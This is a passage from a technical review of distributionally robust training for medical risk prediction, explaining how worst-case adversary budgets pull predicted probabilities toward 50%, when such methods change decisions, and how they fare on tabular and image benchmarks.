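$$\frac{m(x)}{1-m(x)}=\left(\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\right)^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

and p(x) is the source's probability of the outcome. With α = 1, a recovery chance of 20% becomes 33%, and one of 80% becomes 67%. Every prediction moves towards 50% but none crosses it, so the predicted class never changes. The order of the patients doesn't change either. This fits the cardiac-arrest results, where the AUC of the joint-budget method was within 0.001 of ordinary training's at all three sites while its predictions were higher.

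One might hope that a conditional budget escapes the problem, since Sahoo and colleagues found that conditional and joint budgets behave so differently in regression. For this kind of classification it doesn't. Suppose a classifier is wrong with probability e at some x. If Γ limits the likelihood ratio there, its worst-case error at that x is

$$\min\Big\{\Gamma e,\; 1-\frac{1-e}{\Gamma}\Big\},$$

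which again increases with e. The robust choice at each x is therefore the class that is most common in the source, whatever the value of Γ. An average KL budget on the outcomes gives the same answer, because the more common class is at least as good however the adversary divides its budget. RU regression's predicted probabilities behave accordingly, moving towards 50% and stopping there.

Several of the result's limits matter in medicine. One is that it assumes the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A hospital that treats patients whose chance of recovery is above 10% considers a missed recovery nine times as bad as a futile treatment. If a patient's chance is 8%, the hospital would not treat them if it relied on an ordinarily trained model. With Γ = 1.5, the robust model predicts 12%, so the hospital would treat them.

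It also assumes that the adversary can favour either class equally easily, which is false when the adversary can change only the distribution of A. Suppose 55% of patients of a certain kind recover in the source, and the plausible distributions of A allow any recovery rate between 40% and 56%. Predicting recovery could then be wrong up to 60% of the time, and predicting no recovery only up to 56%. The robust classifier therefore predicts no recovery, although most such patients in the source recover. DRUM can change decisions in this way. It can also change how patients are ranked, because the effect of A differs between them.

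With cross-entropy loss, a restricted model is another exception. A linear classifier can't fit every x separately, so reweighting the data changes which patients it fits well and can move the decision boundary. The argument doesn't cover regression, because the adversary can shift the mean of a skewed outcome such as length of stay.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the adversary. The analyst divides the source into groups that might plausibly become more or less common, and the adversary may change only the groups' shares. Allowing the adversary to choose only mixtures of several sources restricts it in a similar way.

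### Robust methods on benchmarks

Broader comparisons give little support to general-purpose robust methods. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the study of natural shifts in tabular data, found that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones, although conditional shift was the most common kind in the data. The choice of underlying model, such as boosted trees instead of a neural network, and how it was tuned affected performance more than the shape or size of the uncertainty set did.

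That finding should make readers cautious about small improvements over a single baseline. A robust neural network that beats an ordinary neural network by 3% may still lose to an ordinary tree ensemble. Sahoo and colleagues sensibly include XGBoost in their comparisons for both the hospital and the survey data. Apart from the local models, Li and colleagues compare only neural networks, and they do not make clear whether the baselines also used Singapore outcomes for tuning.

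Some tests are more favourable to worst-case training. Training with Wen and Yang's diffusion adversary produced less than half the error of ordinary training on natural shifts in electricity data, and Kim and colleagues report large gains on images.

Kim and colleagues treat random subsamples of one source as separate populations. They justify this by suggesting that some subsamples may happen to resemble a particular subpopulation, so that mixtures of them cover targets where that subpopulation is more common. This is very unlikely when the subsamples are large. If a subpopulation makes up 5% of the source, its share of a random subsample of 2,000 images will nearly always be between 4% and 6%. Reweighting such subsamples can't prepare a model for a target where the share is 50%. Dividing the source by a characteristic that separates different populations, such as hospital or year, would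 give the adversary more relevant populations to choose from.
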